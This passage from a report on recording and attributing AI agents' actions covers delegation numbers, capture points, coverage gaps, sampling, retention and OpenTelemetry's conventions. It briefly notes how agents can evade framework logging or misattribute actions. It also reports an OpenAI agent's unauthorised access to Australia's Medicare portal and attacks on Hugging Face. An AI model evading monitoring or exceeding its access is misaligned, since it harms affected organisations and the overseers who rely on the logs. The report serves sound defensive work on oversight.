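For the numbers to be trustworthy, Mishra and Sharad require that nobody reuse one for a different grant, because that would mix the actions of two tickets. A component outside the agent, such as the gateway, should also issue or validate each number and tie it to an authenticated person or service. Otherwise, a compromised agent could attribute its actions to somebody else's ticket by writing that ticket's number into its own records. One number appearing with two different principals is a sign of this.

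Every component that starts an agent has to record the link to its parent. If one framework doesn't pass on the parent's number, the chain breaks. The schema also has room for only one parent, so if a search needs both Maria's request and her manager's approval, the company has to record one as the parent and the other somewhere else.

### The experiment

Mishra and Sharad generated synthetic activity for 10,000 users and 100,000 agents to find out how badly investigators would do without delegation numbers. Each delegation had between 20 and 500 events, and between 10% and 40% of users had at least two delegations running at once. They gave only 60% to 80% of events a trace number, to imitate companies where some tools are not set up for tracing.

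They ran three workflows 3,000 times each. In the parallel workflow, an agent reads from several tools at once and then combines the results. In the multi-agent workflow, agents start other agents and pass on authority. In the retry workflow, an agent fails, backtracks and tries again.

Mishra and Sharad then tried to reconstruct the delegations without delegation numbers, using three methods. The trace method groups events that share a trace number. The time-window method groups events that happen within five seconds, thirty seconds or two minutes of each other, and they report the results for whichever window did best. The hybrid method, which they regard as close to what security teams do now, merges traces and sessions using the time, user, agent and tool.

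Recall is the share of a delegation's events that the method puts in the right group. Ambiguity is supposed to be the number of groupings that fit the telemetry, so 1 is the best score.

| Workflow | Method | Ambiguity (median) | Recall (median) | Recall (5th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | Trace | 1 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Parallel | Time window | 169 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Parallel | Hybrid | 1,543 | 1 | 1 |
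| Multi-agent | Trace | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Multi-agent | Time window | 10,856 | 1 | 1 |
| Multi-agent | Hybrid | 107,718 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry | Trace | 1 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Retry | Time window | 130 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Retry | Hybrid | 1,107 | 1 | 1 |

These figures come from the paper's results table, which differs from the paper's text in two places. The text gives 10,856 as the ambiguity of the trace method and 0.79 as the 5th-percentile recall of the hybrid method, but the table lists both figures under the time-window method. The table is probably right about 10,856, because Mishra and Sharad explain elsewhere that each delegation in the multi-agent workflow happened to produce a single connected trace, and the trace method should do well in that case.

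The trace method's results on the other two workflows are the most useful finding. The median delegation was spread over 35 causally unconnected pieces in the parallel workflow and 55 in the retry workflow. A developer who opened one trace would have seen about a twentieth of what the agent did under that delegation. Mishra and Sharad chose their settings to stress the methods, and how often this happens in real companies depends on how their agents work.

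The multi-agent workflow was meant to be the hard case for tracing, but its traces never broke up, so it did not test the situation in which parent links should help most.

### Perfect scores on both sides

Mishra and Sharad's own method scores 1 for both ambiguity and recall on every workflow. They acknowledge that this is true by construction. The gateway both writes the delegation number onto each event and supplies the list of correct answers, so the method is compared with its own records. The scores also apply only to events that pass through the gateway. In the synthetic data, each tool call had an 80% chance of doing so. If the list of correct answers had included the calls that bypassed the gateway, recall would have been nearer 0.8.

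The hybrid method's perfect recall is no more informative. A method that put every event in the company into one group would also have a recall of 1, because no event would be missing from its group. Suppose the true list for Maria's ticket has five actions, and a method returns those five along with 495 belonging to other people. Its recall is perfect, but 99% of what it returns is wrong. Precision, the share of returned events that belong, would show this, but Mishra and Sharad don't report it. They do mention that the baselines group too much when delegations overlap, and the hybrid's high ambiguity scores also suggest excessive grouping.

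The ambiguity scores are hard to interpret, though. By the paper's definition, ambiguity depends only on the telemetry, so all three methods should have the same score on the same data. And if every grouping fits the telemetry, as the proposition implies, the scores should be far higher, since just 20 events can be grouped in more than 50 trillion ways. The scores must measure something else, perhaps related to how many events each method groups together. A score of 1 doesn't indicate accuracy either, since the trace method scores 1 on the parallel workflow while missing 94% of the typical delegation.

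None of the baselines adds a plain delegation number to ordinary traces. Mishra and Sharad argue against that option earlier in the paper because a bare number doesn't show who may issue it, how grants relate to each other, or what a blank means. These are good reasons, but the experiment doesn't test them, because it only compares recording the delegation with not recording it. A company that added only a verified number to its existing traces might get most of the benefit.

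### Effort and overhead

Mishra and Sharad counted the steps in their own query plans with ordinary logs and with the schema. Tracing authority from one agent to another takes one or two steps with the schema instead of five to eight. Checking whether an agent has begun to touch new kinds of data takes two instead of seven to eleven, and finding a sequence that looks like data theft takes two or three instead of eight to fourteen.

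They measured the overhead on a small deployment in which agents made real tool calls, running each workflow 50 times and producing about 70,000 events. The schema added 247 bytes to each event. The gateway added 0.01 milliseconds to the median call and 0.29 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. Even 0.29 milliseconds would be less than a thousandth of the 1.1 seconds that the agent's second search for Maria took. Queries took about as long with the schema as without it.

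Mishra and Sharad expect the overhead to rise at production volumes, but it would have to rise a great deal to be noticeable next to a model call. They used this deployment only to measure overhead and query times, so all the evidence on reconstruction comes from synthetic data.

### What Maria authorised and what she wanted

Even a perfect record under D-317 would show only what the agent did with Maria's authority, not whether she wanted it done. Booth and colleagues ask how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of both their actions and their intent. Protecting the log helps with the record of actions. For intent, the obvious source is the agent's own explanation, which could already be wrong when it is logged, and protecting the log wouldn't correct it.

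Mishra and Sharad suggest a more modest check that needs no explanation from the agent. Software records the kinds of tools, actions and data used early in a delegation. It raises a flag if the agent later does something more serious, such as sending its first message to someone outside the company, and nobody has approved a wider grant. If the agent began looking up home addresses under D-317, which had so far involved only sign-in records, the software would flag this for a reviewer. The cause could be a hidden instruction in a document, a badly worded ticket or a reasonable change of approach. Mishra and Sharad did not test how often such flags would be false alarms.

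The check would not catch the intruder's ticket, because D-318 asked for home addresses from the start. The credentials would not reveal the intruder either, because the intruder logged in as Maria and the server would have issued a valid token in her name. The record of how each delegation began could help. In Mishra and Sharad's design, the gateway stores the time and login session behind every delegation number, so the security team could look up the sessions behind D-317 and D-318 and check whether one of them started in Lisbon.

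## Where to capture the records and how long to keep them

No single component has all the facts about the agent's second search for Maria. The agent's own software has the prompt version, a gateway would have the delegation number, and only the log store can show that Monday's rule withheld the rows. A company that wants complete records will usually have to capture them in more than one place and match them up.

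### Four capture points

A company can record an agent's actions inside the agent framework (the software library that runs the loop of model calls and tool calls), at a gateway, in the operating system of the agent's machine, or in the target system's own audit log.

| Capture point | What it sees | What it misses | Who can alter or evade it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Prompts, replies, tool choices, versions | What a program does after the agent starts it | The agent's developers, or an attacker who controls the agent | Code in every agent, and updates when the framework changes |
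| Gateway | Calls that pass through it, with principal and delegation | Calls by any other route | Its administrators; an agent with a direct connection can bypass it | Routing every tool through it |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections, and sometimes the text of model calls | What happens inside a remote system, and for whom | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine | Up to 8% more running time in the tests below |
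| Target system's audit log | What the system did and which identity asked | The prompt, the model and often the principal | The system's administrators | Collecting and translating a different format from each system |

Recording inside the framework is the easiest way to start, and it gives the fullest view of how the agent chose its steps. But, as *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out, it relies on a cooperative agent. An agent can escape it with a single shell command, which is an instruction to the operating system that can start any other program. The framework may record the command but not what the program then does. This matters little for the support agent, which has a few fixed tools, but a great deal for an agent that writes and runs code.

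A gateway sits outside the agent, so a faulty agent cannot rewrite the gateway's records. In Mishra and Sharad's test, the gateway added negligible delay.

The target system's log is the most direct evidence of what that system did. In July, Australia's cyber-security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, advised organisations to consider logging agents' actions and outcomes (ASD, 2026). Logging both usually requires two capture points, because the action passes through the gateway but the target system determines the outcome.

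### What researchers' logging systems record

In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) survey 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. They compare the 16 that deal with logging itself on ten criteria:

| Question | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Where does it record? | Whole runs; individual model and tool calls; communication between agents or components |
| What does it record? | Execution context (who took part and in what state); inputs and results; runtime metadata such as times and costs; stated reasoning; permission information |
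| How does it record? | Instrumentation inside the agent's software; interception at a boundary such as a gateway or operating system |

Their discussion names three of the 16 as recording permission information and four as intercepting at boundaries. Only Mishra and Sharad's system appears in both groups. Even the count of three may be too high, because the survey describes one of them as keeping execution paths and agent identities for policy checks, and identities alone don't meet the survey's criterion.

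The counts cover research systems, so they do not show what companies run. They suggest that researchers have put most of their effort into recording what an agent does and much less into recording what permitted it. None of the ten criteria covers whether the log names the person the agent acted for.

The survey also warns that later analysis cannot faithfully recover evidence that nobody recorded at the time. If the framework's log omits the permission, an analyst (or another model) can only infer it.

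### Watching an agent from the operating system

AgentSight captures an agent's activity without changing the agent. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the operating system's kernel. Some of these programs read the agent's exchanges with the model as the machine encrypts or decrypts them. Others record the programs the agent starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes.

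AgentSight then links each action to a model reply in three ways. It traces the chain of processes from the agent to the programs it started. It looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and it matches file names, web addresses or commands in the reply with those in the action.

These links break when an agent's action takes effect later. Suppose an agent writes a script and schedules it to run in an hour. The operating system's scheduler starts the script, so it falls outside the agent's process tree and the time window. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) attach a label for the model exchange to the file and pass it to whatever opens the file later. This reconnected the delayed action with its origin in both of their case studies. They say they have not measured how often labels spread too far or miss a link.

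Both teams measured how much longer a coding agent took while their system was watching it:

| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, tested by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

Zheng and colleagues averaged three runs of each task and Bao and colleagues averaged five, on different machines and code, so small differences in the table mean little. For example, AgentLoupe with label-passing switched off appeared to make compilation 0.1% faster, which must be noise. AgentSight's advertised overhead of under 3% is the mean of its three tasks, and the overhead for code writing was higher.

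An overhead of a few per cent is acceptable for many agents. The larger drawback for attribution is that AgentLoupe's label identifies an exchange with a model, and someone still has to connect that exchange to Maria. Reading decrypted traffic also captures the content of her request, so a company cannot treat this method as collecting only metadata.

### What an absent record means

Suppose a gateway captures 95% of the support agent's tool calls, and the security team finds no record that the agent looked up a home address while handling a certain ticket. The chance that the agent did so anyway depends on how common such lookups are, as well as on the gateway's 5% chance of missing a call, so the team cannot assume it is 5%.

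Say the agent makes one such lookup on 100 of every 1,000 tickets. The gateway records 95 of them and misses 5. That leaves 905 tickets without a record, of which 5 (about 0.6%) involved a lookup. If the agent looked up an address on half of all tickets, the figure would be 25 out of 525, or 4.8%.

This calculation assumes that the gateway misses calls at random, but the gaps are often systematic. For example, if nobody routed the staff directory through the gateway, directory lookups could make up the whole missing 5%. A missing lookup record would then be no evidence that the agent didn't look someone up, while the records for the log store might be complete. An intruder who knows about the gap could also exploit it. The company should therefore measure coverage for each tool separately.

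Even when a gateway records most calls, its records of many jobs can be incomplete. If it captures 95% of calls and misses the rest at random, it has a full record of 77% of jobs with five calls, but only 8% of jobs with fifty. An investigator can use such records to show that the agent took a particular action, but she needs much better coverage to show that she has a complete list of its actions.

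The company can measure coverage by comparing the gateway's records with the target system's log. If the log store lists 1,000 searches by the support agent and the gateway has 950 of them, coverage for that system is 95%. The agent needs its own account for this comparison, because otherwise searches by the other two automations would look like gaps in the gateway's records. The gateway should also number its records and send a regular signal that it is working, so that an investigator can tell a quiet hour from an outage.

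### Recording an unknown principal

When the gateway receives a call but cannot identify the principal, it should write "unknown" in the principal field instead of leaving it blank. A blank could mean that nobody delegated the action, that the gateway failed to identify the principal, or that one tool's software never sends the field. The first may be a security incident, and the other two are faults for different people to fix.

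Searches can also miss records with blank fields. In SQL, the usual language for querying databases, a search for records where the principal is Maria leaves out those where the principal is blank (null), and so does a search for records where the principal is anyone except Maria. An investigator could run both searches, add up the results and not notice that 600 of the week's 10,000 actions were missing.

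With an explicit label, those 600 actions appear as a group. The investigator can tell the security team that her list of Maria's actions may be missing up to 600 entries, and an engineer can check whether most of the labelled actions come from one tool. Filling the gap with a default value, such as the owner of the service account, would be worse than leaving it blank because it would attribute the actions to the wrong person.

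### Why sampling loses refusals

Recording everything can be expensive, so Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring high-risk agents more heavily rather than capturing every reasoning step and tool call. They cite network security, where companies may log one data packet in every thousand. Sampling like this works well for measuring traffic, because a small sample of something common gives a good estimate of the total.

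Refusals can be far rarer. Suppose the company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a week and the payroll rule withholds data from 40 of them. A random 1% sample would contain none of the 40 in about two weeks out of three. If a change to the rule tripled the number to 120, the sample would still contain at most one of them in about two weeks out of three. The company would probably not notice the change and would have almost no examples to investigate.

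Sampling individual calls also leaves gaps in the record of each ticket. If the company kept a random 10% of calls, the chance of keeping all five from Maria's ticket would be one in 100,000. It should instead keep or discard all the calls in a delegation together.

A company that keeps metadata for every action only has to sample the content. It can store the content of every known refusal or failure and a small share of the rest. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a similar two-stage design at Anthropic, which runs a lightweight check on all traffic and a more compute-intensive analysis only on what the check flags. This cut the computing overhead of its safety classifiers from 23% to about 1%.

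If the company keeps all the refusals but only some of the successes, the refusal rate in its records will be too high unless it corrects for the sampling. If it kept all 40 withheld searches and 1% of the other calls, about 1,000, refusals would appear to be 3.8% of calls, when the true figure is 0.04%. The selection rule also has to cover refusals that aren't logged as errors. Maria's searches returned an empty list with a success code, so a rule that kept every error would have treated them as ordinary successes.

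### The Medicare portal

A breach in Australia in 2026 shows how long an agent's actions can go unnoticed by the organisation they affect. An internal OpenAI agent was working on a request to research medical spending when it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

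| Date (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's cyber-security team finds the email |
| 15 September | The team confirms that the vulnerability exists |

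The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the access to 18 June, which is the same moment in US time.

OpenAI learned of the breach from its own records. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI reviewed what Information Age describes as billions of evaluation and training runs. Services Australia learned of the breach from the email, which went to an address for security tips from the public. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email.

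OpenAI said in its email that the model had not needed a private account or password. There was therefore no credential that could have identified the agent or anyone it was acting for, and a token naming both would not have helped. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems failed to detect the breach. That leaves open whether the systems recorded nothing useful or recorded evidence that nobody recognised.

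Records are also of limited use if nobody reads them for weeks. OpenAI had a record of the June run but apparently did not find the breach until August. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they should not. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about a later case within 48 hours.

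Searching old records is expensive too. OpenAI said in October that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents.

No law specified when OpenAI had to tell the other side. The Australian government has since accepted a recommendation to make AI companies report such incidents and plans to introduce legislation in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

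### How long to keep records, and who may read them

OpenAI's email reached Services Australia 83 days after the breach. An organisation that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no records of the breach to check against such an email. OpenAI's review of agent testing goes back to November 2025, almost a year before the hearing. These cases suggest keeping basic records for at least several months, and perhaps a year.

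A company could cheaply keep metadata for a year, since the records would take up only about 215 gigabytes at a million actions a day. It might delete most of the content after a month and keep only what belongs to an open investigation.

The metadata is personal too. Maria's records show when she was working, which systems she needed help with and that someone may have broken into her account. A manager could use records like these to compare employees, which is not why the company collected them. EU and UK data-protection law limits how a company can reuse personal data and forbids keeping it longer than its purpose requires. Srikumar and Nguyen argue for deciding, while designing the format, what to log, who can see it and how long to keep it.

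Developers looking for a fault rarely need Maria's name. The company can give them records with a code in place of her employee number and let only a few investigators look up whom the code refers to. It should log those lookups. The head of security also has an agent working on a standing instruction, so someone outside the security team should be able to inspect that agent's records.

### Detecting changes to the log

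An administrator who can edit the log could remove an embarrassing action or attribute it to someone else. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. Whenever the software adds a record, it computes a hash from the new record and the previous record's hash. If someone later changes record 20931, its hash no longer matches the one used to compute the hash of record 20932.

An administrator with full control of the store could rewrite older records and recompute all the later hashes. To make this detectable, the company can send the latest hash every few minutes to a system that the administrator cannot change. The recomputed hashes would then not match the saved copies. The chain cannot reveal an action that nobody captured, or show that an entry was true when it was written. The best check for both problems is a second capture point under different control.

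A hash chain can make personal data harder to delete, because removing anything from a record changes its hash. The company can avoid this by storing content separately and including only a keyed hash of it in the chain. It can then delete Maria's messages when their retention period ends and still check that the metadata hasn't been altered.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems, which include AI for certain listed uses, such as screening job applicants, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, companies that provide or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

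These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

An agent that answers IT tickets would probably not count as high-risk, but using the company's weekly review of sign-ins to evaluate employees' behaviour might. Even then, Article 12 does not generally require logs to record the principal or the delegation. It lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. A company could therefore meet the Act's logging duties without knowing for whom its agent acted.

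## What existing observability and evaluation tools cover

A company that wants these records can start with the separate tools its operators, developers, testers and security analysts probably already use. Together, these tools hold many of the facts about Maria's ticket, but as normally set up, none reliably records on whose authority the agent acted or why it stopped.

### Infrastructure monitoring

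An infrastructure dashboard would probably be the first place to show that the log store had gone down. But Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, that a request count does not even show what a company spends on its models, because a few calls with very long inputs can cost more than many short ones.

Nobody can pick Maria's two searches out of the log store's total either. A developer could split the total by agent, but splitting it by employee and ticket would create a separate series of numbers for every combination, and these would soon become expensive to store and slow to query.

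### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are the closest thing to a shared vocabulary for agent traces. They give standard names to attributes, which are the labelled facts attached to a span. The project's attribute list, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, includes the following (each full name starts with "gen_ai."):

| Subject | Attributes | Value for Maria's ticket |
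|---|---|---|
| Agent | agent.id, agent.name, agent.version, agent.description | IT-support agent, version 2.4 |
| Conversation | conversation.id | 88213 |
| Model | request.model, response.model, provider.name | Model A, both requested and used |
| Finish reason | response.finish_reasons | "stop" |
| Tool | tool.name, tool.type, tool.description, tool.definitions, tool.call.id, tool.call.arguments, tool.call.result | Log search, with the query and an empty list |

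The separate attributes for the model requested and the model that answered fill a gap in the three schemas compared earlier. There is also an attribute for a prompt's name but none for its version, so a company would have to put the version number in the name.

A trace can follow the conventions and still lack some of these facts. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires the agent's name, its version and the conversation ID only when they are available. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, developers whose own code manages the conversation history may add the ID themselves. Recording prompts and replies is opt-in because they are likely to contain private information.

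No attribute on the list records the principal or the delegation. TinyFish's commentary on the conventions, *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader*, points out that the agent attributes identify the software that ran, which suits a developer, but that an auditor wants to know who authorised it and under what constraints. OpenTelemetry's general vocabulary has an attribute for a user's ID, but this doesn't show what the user permitted.

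One proposed change to OpenTelemetry would mark each agent run as "direct" or as delegated by another agent. The proposal uses "direct" rather than "user" so that the label also covers scheduled jobs and calls from ordinary software. Maria's ticket and the head of security's weekly review would both be labelled "direct". The label would help an engineer find work that one agent passed to another, but it would not identify the person who started that work.

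Refusal has no standard value either. OpenTelemetry's finish reason is free text, with "stop" and "length" as examples. The *FinishReasonType* page in the documentation for Koog, a framework for building agents, lists four standard values: "stop", "length", "tool_calls" and "content_filter". Anything else, including a model provider's own label for a refusal, is recorded as a custom string. "Content_filter" comes closest, but it would not cover the payroll rule, which acted on a search rather than on the model's text. OpenTelemetry's error type attribute applies only when an operation ends in an error, and both of the agent's searches officially succeeded.

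In *Proposal*, GitHub user slovingu8688-beep asks for a standard event to record that a system considered an action and deliberately did not carry it out. The request promotes a particular schema, so it is not a neutral assessment, but the attribute list has nothing for recording such a decision.

These conventions are also still changing. OpenTelemetry (2026) created a separate repository for them on 5 May, and it had 123 open issues by 22 May. The project moved the definitions there in June, according to Wang of TrueFoundry, who found on 21 August that the repository still listed them as "Development" and had no official release. The main website now labels the old entries "Moved", meaning that OpenTelemetry maintains them in the new repository. That repository may have added attributes since the website's list, so a buyer who needs a particular one would need to check there.

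### Model-trace platforms

LangSmith, a closed commercial service, and Langfuse, which is open source, collect traces and display them to developers. A developer can mark functions in the agent's code, and LangSmith shows each run as a tree of steps with much the same contents as the trace of Maria's ticket.

Mishra and Sharad describe such platforms as debugging and monitoring tools, often with ways to inspect prompts and attach evaluations. They say the platforms usually cover one application and are not meant to define what records mean across a company. Mishra and Sharad work for Splunk, which sells competing tools, but the limitation follows from the fact that the platforms receive only what the instrumented code sends. If another team ran the log-analysis agent on a different platform, the support agent's trace could end at the handover.

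Even agents from one developer can have this problem. In IBM's *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, five agents use the same OpenTelemetry-based software, but each writes its own log, so an engineer has to join the logs to follow a request from one agent to the next. The developers say that passing the trace's identifier along with each request would let engineers follow requests directly.

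Many software tools make traces. Wang and colleagues' survey includes a review of open-source tools, which finds that support is most mature for capturing what an agent does. Fewer tools organise the captured records, and they do not yet share a common format.

### Benchmarks and graders

A company needs evaluation to find out whether Maria got an answer, because a trace does not show this. An offline benchmark gives an agent a fixed set of tasks and compares the results with known answers or criteria. An online grader scores real work, using either written rules or another model that reads the trace.

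A benchmark measures success more directly than any other tool here, but only on its own tasks. The IBM team's test set has 351 requests, each labelled with the agent that should handle it. One agent should handle 289 of them, and another should handle three. A system that sent all three to the wrong agent could still score 99% overall. If most of the tasks in the support agent's benchmark were password resets, its overall score could likewise stay high while it handled security tickets badly. A benchmark run before Monday could not have shown the effect of the payroll rule, because the rule did not exist yet.

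Online graders can score Maria's real ticket, but the result depends on the criteria the company chooses. Wang and colleagues note that the same run can satisfy one set of criteria and violate another. A grader that checks for politeness would pass the reply "I'm not able to help with this request", while one that checks whether the agent resolved the ticket would fail it. The failing grade wouldn't show that an access rule caused the refusal.

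Many of the methods researchers have developed for analysing agents' logs work only on finished runs. In the survey's comparison of 47 such studies, nine methods can give their main result while the agent is still working, but none of the 16 methods for diagnosing failures can. Waiting for a run to finish is harmless when calculating a weekly success rate, but Maria needed somebody to take over her ticket that morning.

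### Security logs and OCSF

Security teams usually collect the audit logs of many systems in a single security information and event management (SIEM) system. Because the logs come in different formats, many products translate them into a shared schema, such as the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF).

A SIEM would be the best existing source for what happened in the log store. It could show that the account "automation-02" read sign-in records at 08:42, even if the agent's developers had recorded nothing. Because automations share that account, it couldn't show which one read the records.

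Mishra and Sharad judge existing logs and traces against four requirements: a lasting delegation number on every event, a record of authority separate from the record of cause and effect, links from one delegation to the next, and common names for actions and resources. They find that audit logs partly meet the naming requirement and none of the others, while OpenTelemetry traces partly meet the requirements for delegation numbers and common names. OCSF standardises fields but treats delegation as an optional annotation.

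Their schema meets all four requirements, which is unsurprising because they derived the requirements from their own definition of the problem. The assessment is still useful as a list of what to look for. Its main criticism of audit logs is easy for a company to check by looking for a delegation field in its SIEM.

### Agent platforms

Cloud companies now sell platforms for building and running agents, with identity and monitoring included. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reviews three of the largest. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore became generally available in October 2025. Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry works with Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own identities and entered public preview in November 2025. Google announced its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in April 2026.

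According to Dey and Viradecha, all three have mature identity infrastructure, but their systems for identifying agents are proprietary. This matters little within one platform, but if the support agent ran on Microsoft's platform and handed work to an agent on Amazon's, somebody would have to match the identities in one system to those in the other.

An open identity system does not guarantee good records. Dey and Viradecha favour open networks such as Agentverse, where anyone can register an agent and each agent has a cryptographic address. But when they tested Agentverse in early 2026, it had no log search and kept only a rolling window of each agent's recent logs. An investigator who arrived 83 days late, as Services Australia did, would probably find no record of what happened.

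Microsoft goes further than the OpenTelemetry conventions in recording why something stopped. Its Agent 365 documentation includes a span for decisions by guardrails, checks that can block a request, a reply or a tool call. Microsoft recommends attaching this span to the model call or tool call that the guardrail protects, so an investigator can see which step it affected. The record includes the decision, the guardrail, the policy and details of the agent, but details of the human user are optional. A developer's code has to create the span, and the company's log store would not create one when its payroll rule hid Maria's rows.

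### Coverage by class of tool

In the table below, "Recorded" means the tool has a place for the fact and normal use fills it. "Custom" means the company can record the fact by writing extra code, adding a field or connecting another system.

| Class of tool | Actor | Principal | Session | Delegation | Target system | Outcome cause | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure monitoring | Custom | Absent | Absent | Absent | Recorded | Absent | Custom |
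| OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | Recorded | Custom | Recorded | Custom | Custom | Custom | Custom |
| Model-trace platforms | Recorded | Custom | Recorded | Custom | Custom | Custom | Custom |
| Offline benchmarks | Recorded | Absent | Recorded | Absent | Recorded | Custom | Recorded |
| Online graders | Custom | Custom | Custom | Custom | Custom | Custom | Recorded |
| Security logs and OCSF | Custom | Custom | Custom | Custom | Recorded | Custom | Absent |
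| Agent platforms | Recorded | Custom | Recorded | Custom | Custom | Custom | Custom |

No class of tool is rated "Recorded" for the principal, the delegation or the cause of the outcome. Individual products may do better than their class, and a vendor could reasonably dispute several of the ratings.

OpenTelemetry's coverage is most debatable for the target system. It records the tool's name and has an attribute for a data source the agent uses, which can be a database or any other storage system. A developer could use that attribute to record the log store, but it is meant for stores of background information, so it would be a poor fit for the directory or for the ticket on which the agent left a comment. The same applies to the platforms that rely on OpenTelemetry's conventions.

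Security logs are marked "Custom" for the actor because they record an account, and the support agent doesn't have its own. If it did, the cell would be "Recorded". They are also marked "Custom" for the outcome cause because a log may clearly mark a rejected login but still list a search as a success when a rule hid some of the rows. An administrator might have to change the settings, or the log store itself, for the log to show that rule.

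OpenTelemetry's conventions include an event that can carry an evaluation score, but Wang of TrueFoundry stresses that something else has to produce the score. A vendor might also cite this event to claim that OpenTelemetry covers task success. Online graders do produce a score, so their task success cell is "Recorded", although the score is a judgement and can be wrong. The graders take every other fact from the trace.

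The entries for offline benchmarks describe test runs. They include the agent's version and the systems it used in the test, but not what happened on the morning Maria opened her ticket.

### Would two tools give a field the same meaning?

More than half of the cells in the table are "Custom". A vendor could fairly object that this is hardly a gap, because a developer can add a principal and a delegation number to an OpenTelemetry trace in a few lines of code. Some projects have already added or proposed fields for identity. Microsoft's guardrail span has a field for the user. *0033 Observability*, from the Kube Agentic Networking project for connecting agents on the Kubernetes computing platform, proposes sending a user ID and an agent ID with each request.

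This closes the gap only if two tools that receive the same field interpret it in the same way, and for the user ID they might not. Kube Agentic Networking defines it as the user who delegated authority, while Microsoft's field is for details of a human user. On Maria's ticket, both would contain Maria. In the weekly review of payroll sign-ins, the head of security delegated authority, but no human takes part in the session, so a developer could reasonably leave Microsoft's field empty. An investigator who combined the two sets of records and searched for the head of security would then find only some of his reviews.

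The Kubernetes proposal sends its IDs in "baggage", a standard way to pass small pieces of data between services. Baggage has no built-in check that a value is genuine, so the gateway would have to set or verify the user ID.

Standard fields can also differ in meaning between systems. OpenTelemetry warns that an evaluation score of 1 could mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another, and recommends recording a readable label beside the number. The recorded provider name may also differ from the actual provider, because several companies offer models through software designed for OpenAI's interface. Two tools monitoring the same call could record different provider names while both following the conventions.

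One fact can also appear under two names. Greptime (2026), a database vendor's review of OpenTelemetry's conventions, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.37 replaced the attribute "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", and the value for the company xAI, formerly "xai", is now "x_ai". OpenTelemetry says that existing software using version 1.36 or earlier should not switch to the newer names by default, so that updates don't break dashboards. A company with an old library in one agent and a new one in another will therefore have both names in its data, and a search for only one will miss some calls.

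Custom fields drift more easily, because often nobody is responsible for their meaning. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, an issue from the open-source website software project Drupal, gives an example. Drupal's AI software linked related calls by putting tags with special prefixes on their spans. Each dashboard or debugging tool needed its own way of interpreting the prefixes to show the links. A later change introduced a new prefix that no existing tool could read. The issue proposes using OpenTelemetry's standard conversation attribute instead.

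Wang and colleagues found that existing methods for translating records into one schema are better at giving them the same structure than the same meaning, because the translation still depends on rules written for each source. One system in their survey uses a language model to translate records, which makes it more tolerant of changes in format. However, in a test of the prototype, more varied events could lower its success rate.

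Custom attributes work well for a company that controls its agents, gateway and log store. The company can write down what each field means, name someone to approve changes, and have the gateway fill in the principal and delegation. For the support agent, this might be a few weeks' work. Custom attributes work much less well when records pass between vendors, because no single company can settle the definitions and the shared conventions do not yet include these fields.

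### Five questions for a buyer

A vendor's demonstration will probably use an example that works. A buyer can learn more by setting up the IT-support agent in a test environment, with copies of the ticketing system, directory and log store, and trying to answer these five questions with the tool.

1. For whom did the agent run this search, and where did the name come from? The buyer opens a ticket as Maria and writes another employee's name in the text. The record should contain Maria's employee number, taken from her login. The buyer then sends a call with no principal at all. The tool should mark it "unknown", and a search for unknown principals should find it. With only OpenTelemetry's standard AI attributes, the support agent would fail this test.

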